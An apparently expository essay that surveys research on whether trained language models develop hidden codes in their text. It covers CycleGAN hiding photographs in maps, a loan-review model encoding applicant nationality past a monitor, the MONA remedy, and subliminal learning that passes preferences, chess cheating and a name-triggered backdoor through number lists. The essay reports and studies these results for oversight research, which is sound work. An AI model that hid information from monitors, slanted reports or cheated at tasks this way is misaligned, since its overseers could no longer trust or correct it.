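Another commenter asked why training would reward a code at all. If the system already knew the answer or a relevant fact at the first step, it could write that down in plain words and carry on.

We can compare the two options by their KL penalties. If the reference, having seen the fact, would state it with probability *s*, then always stating it incurs a penalty of log(1/*s*) nats. When the reference would almost always have stated the fact anyway, this penalty is close to zero and smaller than the comma's. At *s* = ½ the two penalties are equal. When the reference would state the fact only once in a hundred times, stating it openly incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats, and the comma's penalty is much smaller. Any competent reader can also understand an open statement without first learning a code, an advantage that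 the KL penalty doesn't measure.

Ray accepted that the system will mostly reason openly when the reasoning is straightforward and close to what the original model would write. Ray made an exception for ideas that are awkward to put into words, such as concepts with no name yet. The commenter allowed another, where a model reads a passage, makes notes, and later has to answer questions from the notes alone. The model doesn't know what the questions will be, so any extra detail that the wording can hold might help. A rule against mentioning the fact would have a similar effect, as would the preference for short answers in Branwen's story. Hidden codes are therefore unlikely where a model is free to say what it knows, but the objection is much weaker where something discourages the model from doing so.

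Another objection is that training should change grammar last. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) showed that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to updating a belief. The original model is the prior, the rewards are the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated belief. The commenter who had corrected Ray on KL divergence used this equivalence to argue that codes would appear in ideas before they appeared in commas. In this argument, language models learn nearly perfect grammar early and coherent ideas late, so their priors about grammar are much stronger, and the evidence should change the ideas first.

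This objection is persuasive for codes that break the rules of grammar. If the reference model gives a misplaced comma a probability of one in a thousand, the reward has to multiply its odds by about a thousand before the model writes it half the time. But when a comma is optional, a model can be certain that both versions of the sentence are grammatical and still give them equal probability, so the prior is no obstacle to a code. The objection does limit the number of places where a code could easily form, which is a reason to look at openers and connectives, where models are often uncertain, before word endings, where they rarely are. Ray answered that only experiments could settle the matter.

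### Early attempts to produce the effect

An experiment in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) had already produced something close to it with small networks. A speaker network saw two pictures and had to describe one so that a listener network could pick it out. In the most relevant version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for that picture, so every message was fluent and true. The researchers then varied which parts of the two networks learned from the shared reward.

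| Parts that learned from the reward | Listener trained with the speaker | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% correct | 92% correct |
| That choice and the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| That choice and both networks' vision | 96% | 88% |

As more parts of the system learned together, the trained listener got better at picking the right picture and people got worse. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. The researchers suggested that the speaker and listener had come to use the sentence for something narrower, such as a yellow hat, or even for the brightness of the picture.

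The same work tested a KL penalty on a speaker that wrote its own captions. Without the penalty, the captions degenerated into strings such as "it is camping camping", and people scored 62% while the trained listener scored 82%. With it, the captions were far more fluent, but people still scored lower than the trained listener, at 69% compared with 79%.

These results support the idea that two networks can develop a private convention inside ordinary sentences. They are weaker evidence that the same could happen with commas, because different captions of a picture mention different things. The speaker was choosing content as well as wording, and the content already had some connection to the picture.

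Fabien Roger tried to remove that natural connection in *Some negative steganography results*, published in December 2023. In the first experiment, he told GPT-2 Large, a small and already old model, that a film review was "red" or "blue" and had it complete the review. A second model then guessed the colour from the review alone. The two models trained together, and GPT-2 was rewarded when the guess was right. After 200 rounds of 128 reviews each, the guesses were still no better than chance, and weakening the KL penalty made no difference.

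Two controls showed that the training could change what GPT-2 wrote. When the reward was for positive reviews, the reviews quickly became more positive. And when Roger first trained GPT-2 on reviews that sometimes contained words related to the right colour, it learned to use those words more often, and the second model learned to rely on them. This second control resembles the 52% example because the training strengthened a correlation that already existed. The training failed when there was no correlation to start from.

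Ryan Greenblatt ran the other experiment, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model answered requests from users who said they were under or over 40. Greenblatt fine-tuned a copy to guess the user's age group from the answer. He kept only the answers for which the guess was right and GPT-4 Turbo detected no obvious hint about age, and trained the next version of the model on 500 of them. After six iterations, the guesses were not significantly better than chance. When Greenblatt allowed obvious hints, the model used them often and more than 70% of the guesses were correct, which fits the objection that obvious hints are easier to learn than hidden ones.

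Roger warned against reading much into this result. The experiments took only a couple of days, Roger claimed little expertise in reinforcement learning, and Roger thought better training would very likely succeed. A commenter found it suspicious that even GPT-3.5 could not learn so simple a code, and wanted a version of the set-up that did produce one, so that researchers could remove ingredients one at a time to see which mattered. Without a working version, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the difficulty of the task or from a flaw in the training. The small training sets may be part of the problem. In 500 answers, chance correlations can be as large as the lean in the 52% example, and a model that relies on them will do no better on new text. In October 2024 Roger added a note that other researchers had since obtained positive results in similar set-ups, with codes that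 people could easily understand.

More recently, Bright Liu trained a much larger model to hide one bit in its text and then recover it, and the model learned to do this reliably (*Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, 2026). The prompt set this task, so the result shows that training can teach a model to send a hidden bit, but not that a model would start doing so by itself.

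### Making models read each other's notes

If a private code depends on quirks that a writer and reader share, a reader with different quirks should be unable to use it. A commenter on Ray's post had proposed several defences along these lines, such as rewording the notes between steps, deleting parts of them at random, and having separately trained models respond to each other's notes.

*Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* develops the last of these. Two models that have both learned from human writing will express the plain meaning in similar ways. They have no common standard for hidden information, so each will probably encode it differently. Connecting the two and training them together would help only at first, because they would eventually agree on a new code. The paper proposes saving a copy of each model at intervals, then training each model towards notes that the saved copies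 of both would also have been likely to write. This penalises phrases that only one model would use, which should remove private codes and leave ordinary language alone.

The signalling game gives this some support. Two pairs of players who start from balanced urns will settle on opposite codes half the time. For ten independent commas, the chance that both pairs settle on the same ten conventions is 1 in 1,024. But Argiento and colleagues note that unequal starting urns change the odds of each code. If both pairs' urns start with the same imbalance, the pairs are more likely to end up with the same code. Two models that began as copies of one model may therefore be too similar for this defence to work, even if they were later trained separately.

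*Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* acknowledges that some ways of hiding information may be natural enough for both models to find. It also predicts that the internal machinery for hiding information would remain after this training, so a code could return quickly once the pressure stopped. The post proposed testing the method on networks that compress pictures of faces but reported no results. The 2020 captioning work offers a little indirect evidence. People understood 75% of the messages from a speaker trained with a KL penalty and a fixed listener, compared with 69% when the listener learned alongside the speaker.

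Some researchers now test whether models can follow each other's reasoning, which could in principle reveal a private code. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning on mathematical word problems before the answer, then asks that model and others to predict where the reasoning was heading. A model that got much more out of its own traces than other capable models did might be using a code, or it might just be more familiar with its own way of solving problems. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) warns that successful transfer is also ambiguous, because a trace can help another model by containing the answer, by supplying part of the reasoning, or by interacting with what the second model can already do. Paraphrasing the trace could help to distinguish these explanations from a code.

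## Hidden information in two training tasks: aerial maps and loan reviews

Early attempts to train a hidden code into language models mostly failed, but an image program had already developed one by 2017. CycleGAN learns to convert one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, from a separate collection of each kind with no matching pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The maps it drew looked normal but contained faint patterns from which it could rebuild the original photographs.

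### Why the training rewarded hiding

CycleGAN trains two networks together. One of them, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map *F*(*x*), and the other, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photograph *G*(*y*). Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and *F* and *G* score better when they fool the discriminators. This makes the maps look realistic but not accurate, since *F* could turn every photograph into a convincing map of somewhere else. CycleGAN therefore adds a second requirement, called cycle consistency. A photograph converted to a map and back should match the original, and so should a map converted to a photograph and back:

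cycle loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Each pair of bars denotes the pixel-by-pixel difference between two pictures. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this loss its usual weight of 10, compared with 1 for fooling the discriminators.

The cycle loss is supposed to make *F* preserve the content of the photograph, for example by drawing a road where the photograph has one. But a street map leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of trees, so a single map is correct for many different photographs. *G* can't reliably recover these details from the visible map alone, and the cycle loss penalises its errors. *F* can't draw the trees on the map, because a discriminator would detect them. Both losses can be low only if *F* records the details in a form that *G* can read and the discriminator can't detect.

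Pictures can hide a lot of information. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each usually between 0 and 255. If nobody noticed a change of one level in any of them, the picture could carry 196,608 hidden bits, compared with the earlier estimate of 20 bits for a 1,000-token answer.

### What the maps contained

One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. On the map, the roof was plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the right places when *G* converted the map back. Chu and colleagues saw details return like this with nearly every photograph they tried. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, areas that had looked blank showed a fine texture that a real map lacked.

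Adding random noise to the maps before converting them back changed the returned photographs. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, had almost as much effect as stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also ruined the returned photograph. Smoother noise, which changed neighbouring pixels together, had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint texture, not in the visible streets and blocks.

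The researchers also tested how the code worked. They edited a tree into a photograph of a grass field, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* returned a photograph with both trees. But when they added one of the changes to a different map, a tree did not always appear, so the code depended partly on the rest of the picture.

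Chu and colleagues could also make *G* turn almost any map into a photograph of their choice by adjusting the map's pixels step by step. The altered map looked identical to the original. Because the researchers made these maps themselves, this shows only that *G* responds to faint patterns. The roof dots show that *F* used such patterns too. As training continued, smaller alterations were enough, which suggests that *G* was becoming more sensitive to the signals. In the comma example, the writer's and reader's habits strengthened each other in much the same way.

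### Attempts to remove the hidden channel

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) tested two remedies. The first adds noise to the map during training, before *G* receives it, so that *F* cannot rely on faint patterns. The second adds a discriminator that receives a photograph together with its returned version and predicts which is the fake.

To measure how much the networks were still hiding, the researchers replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps. This removes the faint texture but keeps the visible map, so it is similar to a paraphrase test. They then recorded how much worse the returned photograph became. They did the same with scenes from a driving game, which the networks converted into diagrams with one colour for cars, another for trees and so on.

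| Version | Extra error without the texture, street maps | Extra error without the texture, game scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CycleGAN | 21.8 | 27.4 |
| With noise | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| With the extra discriminator | 7.5 | 11.4 |

Both remedies reduced the hiding but did not end it. In the game scenes, the version with the extra discriminator still hid road markings. That version also gave the cycle loss a much lower weight, which may explain part of the improvement. The accuracy of the visible maps rose slightly, from 23.3% to about 24%, so the hidden information had not been helping *F* to draw better maps. The standard version could return the right photograph even when the visible picture was wrong. In one scene, it coloured a car as a building and a tree, and then restored the car perfectly.

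Other researchers have blurred or compressed the intermediate picture, or dropped the requirement to rebuild the more detailed one. Wu and colleagues gave the extra information its own channel. They worked on the reverse problem, in which the maps contain place names that aerial photographs lack, so a standard CycleGAN hides the names in the photograph it generates. Their program separates out whatever has no counterpart in a photograph and passes it directly to the network that redraws the map. It also adds noise to the photograph to destroy any hidden copy. Chu and colleagues had similarly suggested adding an image channel to hold the missing details. Both ideas fit the earlier objection that a system gains little by hiding information it can pass on openly.

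### The same arrangement with words

A similar loop can use text in place of the map. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied pairs of models: a writer that describes another model's activations in English, and a reader that tries to rebuild the activations from the description. The two are trained together and scored on how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. For one set of experiments, Dingeto used simple stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so that it was known whether each statement in a description was true.

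In all five standard training runs, the pair developed a private code made of false statements. A description might give the wrong value for some detail, but the reader needed that value to rebuild the activations. Dingeto then replaced the reader with one trained without the pair's descriptions. For the details that carried codes, the share of statements that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still worked with the new reader, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reader.

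This is better evidence of a private code in text than the captioning experiment, in which the speaker chose among true captions. But the code was in the content, and anyone who knew the facts could see that the statements were false. The score did not penalise false statements, so the writer could use them as freely as synonyms. The templates were also much simpler than ordinary prose.

### Loan reviews that may not mention nationality

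Anwar and colleagues planted codes in summaries of loan applications. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a loan task to see whether ordinary reinforcement learning would produce a signal nobody had planted. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small commercial model from Google, on invented applications that gave each person's age, income, expenses, occupation, education, gender and nationality.

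The researchers labeled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed 30% of these labels at random, and made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. As a result, comparing income with expenses predicted the final label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it.

The model handled each application in two steps. First it listed the most relevant factors for a later decision-maker who would not see the application. A second, unchanging Flash model checked this summary for direct or indirect references to nationality and deducted up to 1 point. The model then saw only its own summary and had to accept or reject the applicant, earning 1 point for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one. Without nationality, the best average reward for the decision was

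0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With nationality it was 1.

Across five training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the reward above 0.4, while the deductions for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002. Farquhar and colleagues then switched the nationality in each application and left everything else, including the right answer, unchanged, and the model's reward fell sharply. Because the model saw only the summary when it made its decision, information about nationality must have reached it through the summary.

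One pair of summaries shows how this could happen. A teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 asked for $5,000. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary described "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and a relatively small loan. When she was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income and that the loan was "still significant". The Welsh applicant's summary praised her master's degree as a sign of higher earning potential, while the English applicant's said her income already reflected the degree. Some other negative summaries stressed information that no application contained, such as a credit history or the purpose of the loan.

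An accident in one experiment suggests that the deductions didn't teach the model to hide nationality. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention it, and still slanted the summaries. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so it was probably much more likely to produce a slanted summary by chance than an open statement. The experiment shows that rewarding good decisions can produce a disguised signal, but not that penalising open mentions caused the disguise.

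### How MONA changes the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the summary gets credit for what happens later. If a slanted summary leads to a right decision, training makes similar summaries more likely. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, removes this link:

| | Reward that trains the summary | Reward that trains the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Monitor's score + decision reward | Decision reward |
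| MONA | Monitor's score | Decision reward |

In practice, the software divides each two-step task into two separate one-step tasks before it updates the model. The optimization is "myopic" because it ignores the later consequences of each step. To make up for this, an overseer can add "non-myopic approval", a prediction of how useful the step will be. At each step, the general method favours the action with the highest value of

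immediate reward + overseer's approval

In the loan task, the monitor's score was the only feedback on the summaries, so a summary earned no extra reward for revealing nationality through its tone.

In the comma example, MONA would not reward the writer for strengthening the code, so the writer's comma would still match the hidden bit 52% of the time. The reader could still learn to follow the comma every time, but it would then be right only 52% of the time.

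The reader can still exploit a signal that appears by accident. In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) suggested that reading about a Welsh applicant might make a model think of dragons and slightly change its summary. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, agreed that some such statistical link probably existed, and that stronger training might teach the model to use it. He added that such an accident is much more likely when one bit is enough, as it is here, than when the task requires more information.

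This didn't happen to any noticeable degree in the experiment. The MONA model got a reward of about 0.4, the most it could get without using nationality, and switching the applicants' nationalities barely changed it. Its summaries also tended to be more neutral.

MONA thus gave up the possible reward between 0.4 and 1, which is what the researchers wanted in this task. In other tasks, the lost reward could come from good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which baffled expert players when the Go program AlphaGo played it and later proved brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned such a move. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could monitor well enough without it.

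The loan task also made it easy for the model to write useful summaries without being rewarded for them. Each application contained only a few facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat nearly everything. Lindner expected performance to drop if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short. An overseer could reduce that drop by also scoring whether the summary included the relevant facts.

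That score would have to come from reading the summary, not from the resulting decision. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the summaries, the model in training quickly learned to slant the summaries again. The frozen model responded to the slant, so nationality affected the decisions even under MONA.

### Hidden wording or a visible change of emphasis?

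The frozen model had never trained with the model that wrote the summaries, so it could not have learned a private code from the writer. It responded instead to the positive or negative tone of the summaries, as a person might. By contrast, a person looking at CycleGAN's maps would not see the faint texture in them.

Farquhar and colleagues also gave the frozen model summaries from different stages of ordinary reinforcement learning. With early summaries, it earned almost as much reward as the model in training, but by the end it earned only about half as much. The researchers concluded that the model in training first learned to write summaries that would sway any similar reader, then developed a better strategy that depended on its own decision step.

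The gap does not show that the later strategy used hidden wording. It was about as large under MONA, where the summaries did not pass on nationality and the model had learned to make better decisions from neutral facts. Under ordinary training, the model might have learned to reject anyone whose summary raised a doubt, while the frozen model was more lenient. The frozen model was also a poor stand-in for an outsider, because it came from the same family as the model that wrote the summaries and could share some of its quirks.

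The published summaries differ mostly in content. "Very little disposable income" and "a very low debt-to-income ratio" mean different things, and a faithful paraphrase would keep them distinct. Readers can see this part of the signal but not the reason for it. Someone who reads only the English applicant's summary sees a cautious review and cannot know that a Welsh applicant would have received a kinder one. In the talk *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar gave the example of one summary that compared the loan with the applicant's income and another that compared it with disposable income. He said that even a careful reader would find such a shift hard to detect without seeing both versions.

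The exact wording may also have carried a signal. Lindner said the researchers had guesses about how the model encoded nationality but the answer was "not super clear". Paraphrasing the summaries without changing their facts or emphasis could help show whether it did. Comparing the average tone of many Welsh and English summaries would reveal the bias either way, but the person checking would already need to suspect nationality.

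The two tasks also differ in how easily training could produce a code. CycleGAN's training algorithm can calculate how a tiny change to any pixel of the map would affect the returned photograph, and adjust *F* accordingly. Words do not change by tiny amounts, and the training signal in the loan task was only a score for each attempt, so the model had to produce a useful slant by chance before training could strengthen it. The model needed to pass on only one bit, and tone is an obvious way to do so. A code in commas would have been harder to find and would have earned no extra reward.

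Farquhar and colleagues came closer to an arbitrary code in an auction experiment, which they left out of their main results. Two models bid against each other, each with a private limit on what it could pay. The winner earned the difference between its limit and the price, so both could have earned more over time by letting the one with the higher limit win at a low price. At one point in training, a model would open with a bid of 0.0001 if its limit was unusually high and 0.01 if its limit was low. Both bids were tiny, so the choice between them mattered mainly as a signal. But neither this code nor openly sharing the limits lasted, and the models went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers thought problems with the training were the most likely reason.

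## Number sequences that pass on a preference for owls

In the map and loan tasks, training rewarded a model for passing on hidden information. A language model can also pass on a preference without being rewarded for it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the lists, and the copy named the owl as its favourite animal considerably more often than before. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

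### The owl experiment

The teacher is an ordinary chatbot with an extra instruction in its context, which begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." It receives thousands of requests unrelated to animals. Each gives a few numbers and asks for up to ten more. A typical answer starts "285, 574, 384". Almost any number would fit the request equally well, so nearly the whole answer is a series of free choices. The instruction about owls stays in the context while the teacher writes, so it can slightly change the probability of each number.

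A program then discards every answer that breaks a strict format, which leaves only numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the requests and the remaining answers. Finally, they ask it 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word" and count how often it names the owl.

The researchers compared the student with the original model and with a second student, trained on numbers that the original model wrote without any instruction. The second comparison is needed because fine-tuning on numbers might by itself change a model's answers about animals. The effect appeared for several animals and trees.

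The lists can hold far more information than is needed to identify one animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* with 10,000 answers per student. With ten numbers from 0 to 999 in each answer, the lists could carry at most about a million bits in total, and picking out one animal from 50 takes fewer than six. A bias too small to notice in any single list could therefore be enough to pass on the preference.

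The size of the effect varies a great deal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles text and pictures, and 100,000 lists per teacher. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 8% of its answers, and students of cat-loving teachers did so in 42%. Students of owl-loving teachers named the owl only 9% of the time, while students of teachers that loved crimson chose it as their favourite colour 65% of the time.

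Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals with Qwen2.5-7B, and preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer. A preference for peacocks transferred after ten passes through the training data, but not after two. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-3-4b, and researchers dispute how far it depends on the use of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute. In the discussion below their post about the work, Cloud and colleagues reported that they could not transmit "wealth seeking behavior". They had more success with Qwen2.5-7B when the test question began with a few numbers, as the training examples did.

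### Code, reasoning traces and misaligned behaviour

Cloud and colleagues got the same kind of result when the teacher wrote program code or reasoning traces for mathematics problems instead of number lists. They also used reasoning traces to test a more worrying trait, misalignment, which means behaving in ways a model's developers would not want. Training on insecure program code had made this teacher misaligned. The researchers kept only the traces that reached the right answer and looked harmless. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated, open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

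A reasoning trace contains much more information than a list of numbers, so a filter has more chances to miss something. But number lists also transmitted misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would cheat at chess against a program they could not otherwise beat, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. They made a teacher cheat by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, and it won 91% of its games. They then had it write 100,000 number lists. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers that had not been made to cheat. Each figure for a single student comes from only 64 games.

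Besides the lists, these students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens at each position. These carry much more information than the text alone. If a teacher writes "approved", the probabilities show immediately whether it gave that word a 50% or 52% chance, while a student with only the text would need thousands of examples to find out. Developers do train models this way, but someone who has only the published text of another model cannot.

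### Looking for owls in the numbers

Blank and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the filter missed some reference to the trait. They found that a teacher's love of cats still passed on when they had Claude Haiku 4.5 reject any list that might allude to cats. Possible allusions included a 9 for nine lives, a 4 for paws, and 99 97 116, the computer codes for the letters of "cat".

Cloud and colleagues read many of their examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models that they asked to classify the data could not reliably detect the traits either. When they put the examples into a model's context instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the traits, so the number lists have their effect through training. One reader of the post had worried that a misaligned model could use such signals to sway a weaker model supervising it, and another replied that the failure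 in context was good news for monitoring. However, Amjith and colleagues cite work by Zur, Ying and colleagues in which prompting a model with "087" could make it favour owls.

The best evidence against a readable reference to owls in the numbers is that their effect depends on the student model. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of one based on Qwen2.5. If certain numbers suggested owls in some general way, any capable model should be able to learn the association. A reader wondered whether the transfer failed because Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, while the GPT model probably has a token for every number up to 999. Cloud and colleagues answered that transfer also fails between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which divide text into the same tokens. Transfer did work between GPT-4.1 and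 GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved model. That fits a theorem in the original work, which assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights.

Someone with access to the student's weights can find the trait even though a reader of the lists cannot. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes training made to each student with the original model's internal representations of 12,688 English words. The best-matching word was the trait itself for 24 of 30 students, and the trait was among the top ten for all 30. For the students whose trait was a preference for cats, the best match was "kitten".

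### A tendency, not a message

The owl teacher does not need to encode its preference deliberately, and nobody chose a code or told the student how to read one. The usual instruction does end by telling the teacher to "imbue" its answers with its love for the animal, which a teacher might try to obey even when it writes numbers. But Cloud and colleagues also transmitted preferences from teachers that had acquired them through fine-tuning, and so had no such instruction in their context.

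The student also learns something less precise than a preference for owls. One reader repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano and found that the student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did. But it also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal 1.05% of the time, compared with less than 0.0005% for the original model. Part of the effect may simply be that the student has become more likely to produce the word "owl".

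Amjith and colleagues examined this by training students on lists from teachers that hated something. The students sometimes acquired the teacher's attitude and sometimes little more than the topic. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers. The attitude made a clear difference with owls and crimson. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal, and students of crimson-hating teachers chose crimson only 3% of the time.

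A student can also pick up preferences related to the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues noted that a student trained on owl numbers might also come to prefer other birds. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured such effects for sets of 30 colours, animals and cities. For every teacher, they calculated how much more probable each of the 30 possible answers had become. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 56% of cases one of those answers was closely related to the favourite. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". With a teacher that loved vermilion, the log-probability of "red" rose by 10.9 nats and that of "scarlet" by 6.2, while that of "vermilion" rose by only 0.16, making it about 17% more likely.

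A message would have to come through much more intact than this. One reader asked whether a teacher that had memorised a made-up constant of a couple of hundred digits could pass it on through unrelated text. The reader guessed that it could not, because fine-tuning pushes a model in a general direction that other outputs reveal only approximately. On this view, a student could become more likely to do things it already knew how to do, but could not learn anything new. One of the researchers also doubted that a password of arbitrary length would get through.

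### Skills and conditional behaviours

Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that some new abilities can pass to a student, so the reader's view was partly wrong. They also tested whether a student could acquire a behaviour that appears only under a certain condition.

| What the teacher had learned | Teacher | Student | For comparison | What the student learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 95% correct | 60% correct | 27% for the original model | Text |
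| Imitating a random network | 92% of variation explained | 38% | 27% for a simple linear formula | Probabilities |
| Answering in French after a female name | 96% of such prompts | 24% | 0% after a male name or no name | Probabilities |

The letter-counting result comes closest to the original experiment. The teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of unusual words. It then answered everyday requests, and the researchers removed any that involved counting or spelling. The student trained only on the remaining 11,000 answers. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 27%. The original model also stayed at about 27% when the researchers gave it written advice on how to count instead of training it. A student based on another company's model, Nemotron, gained nothing from the teacher's answers, although it learned the task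 well from direct examples. The original model could already count letters a little, so the student may have improved an existing skill.

For the second task, the researchers created an entirely new rule by giving a small neural network random weights, so that it turned any four numbers into four others in an arbitrary way. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the rule. It then wrote lists of words and answered everyday requests, and the researchers removed digits and anything else related to the task. The student explained 38% of the variation, more than a linear formula could, so it had learned some of the rule's more complicated structure. But this was the best result from three random networks. On the other two, the students explained 21% and 25%, slightly less than the linear formulas did.

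When the student learned this task from text alone, it picked up the form of the answers but not the rule. Its answers explained none of the variation, but it did learn to give four numbers separated by commas, which the original model had done in only 0.1% of cases.

The third behaviour is a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. The student trained on number lists that contained no names or French, yet it answered in French only after female names, including names the teacher had never seen in training. The share of French answers ranged from 15% to 39% across three students. The backdoor also passed through text alone, but this took 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. Even then, the share peaked at 17% and ended at 8.5%.

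These results depend heavily on details of the training. The best results for all three tasks came from changing only the parts of the model that handle attention, which Dubiński and colleagues say is not standard practice. When they also fine-tuned the rest of the network in the same way, the share of French answers never exceeded 1%. They present the experiments as evidence that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens when companies train their models.

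### From numbers to pictures

A preference acquired from numbers can even affect pictures. The image generator Qwen-Image uses Qwen3-VL-8B to process a written request before another network draws the picture. Amjith and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL-8B with their student models, which had trained only on number lists, and left the drawing network unchanged.

With a student of a cat-loving teacher, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the request "My favorite cute creature." The effects for students of lion- and tiger-loving teachers were smaller, between 4 and 5 points. Colours and artistic styles rose by less than one point. The colour students had still learned from their training, as their internal representations of unrelated pictures had moved towards their colour about as much as the animal students' had moved towards their animal. But training shifts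 the representation of every word in a request by a similar amount. That can change which animal appears in the picture, whereas the colour of a dress depends mostly on the single word "dress".

### A trait that arrives through a judge's scores

In all these experiments, the student learned from something the teacher had written. In much current training, a model learns from its own outputs, and another model only scores them. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a biased judge can change a student just by choosing the better of two answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the judge scores each answer. This is the closest of these experiments to the self-training Alex Ray had in mind.

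Their students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each request, the student wrote eight lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, for example because of an instruction that began "You love elephants." It never wrote anything for the student. A list's score *r* was simply the log-probability that the judge gave to it. The software then compared each list *c* with the other seven:

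A(c) = (r(c) − average score) / standard deviation

Training made lists with a positive *A* more probable and the rest less so. To see how this could affect elephants, let *B* be the student's preference for elephants over, say, tigers, measured by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names. For a small training step,

change in B ≈ η Σ A(c) k(c)

where η sets the size of the step, and *k*(*c*) measures how closely making list *c* more probable goes together with raising *B*. Every list has some such accidental connection, because the same weights produce both the lists and the answers about animals. If the judge's love of elephants happens to raise the scores of lists with a positive *k*, the student's preference for elephants grows.

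The judges' preferences affected their scores in ways that had little to do with animals. They favoured strings of invented words that shared letters with the animal's name. When they scored numbers, each animal biased them towards larger or smaller values, regardless of the animal's real size. Changing "love" to "hate" in the instruction left much of this bias in place, so it came mostly from the mention of the animal.

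Reinforcement learning changes a student in many other ways, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. The two students in a pair started from the same weights and received the same requests, but their judges preferred different animals. The researchers planned 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student produced too few valid lists. In 18 of the remaining 46, the two students' preferences differed in the same direction as their judges' preferences, by more than chance would readily explain. Six of those 18 used only numbers.

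The odds of naming one animal over the other typically differed by only about 7% between the two students. When Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in 12 combinations, they saw a change in only two, and neither was convincing once they allowed for the number of tests.

They had good evidence that the judge's preference caused the effect. In two combinations, they had both judges score every list and trained the students on the average. This removed only the part of the score on which the judges disagreed, which had made up only a few per cent of the variation. The students changed as much overall as before, but the difference in their preferences disappeared. No combination met the researchers' standard when the judge came from the other model family, and neither did any of the 16 with larger judges. Those judges also had leanings, but favoured different lists.

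This supports one part of Ray's argument. Selecting among a model's own outputs can teach it something that is not explicit in those outputs, and the KL penalty in these runs did not prevent this. But the information went from the judge to the student. The student's lists did not become a code for passing a fact to a later reader, and the reward did not favour such a code.

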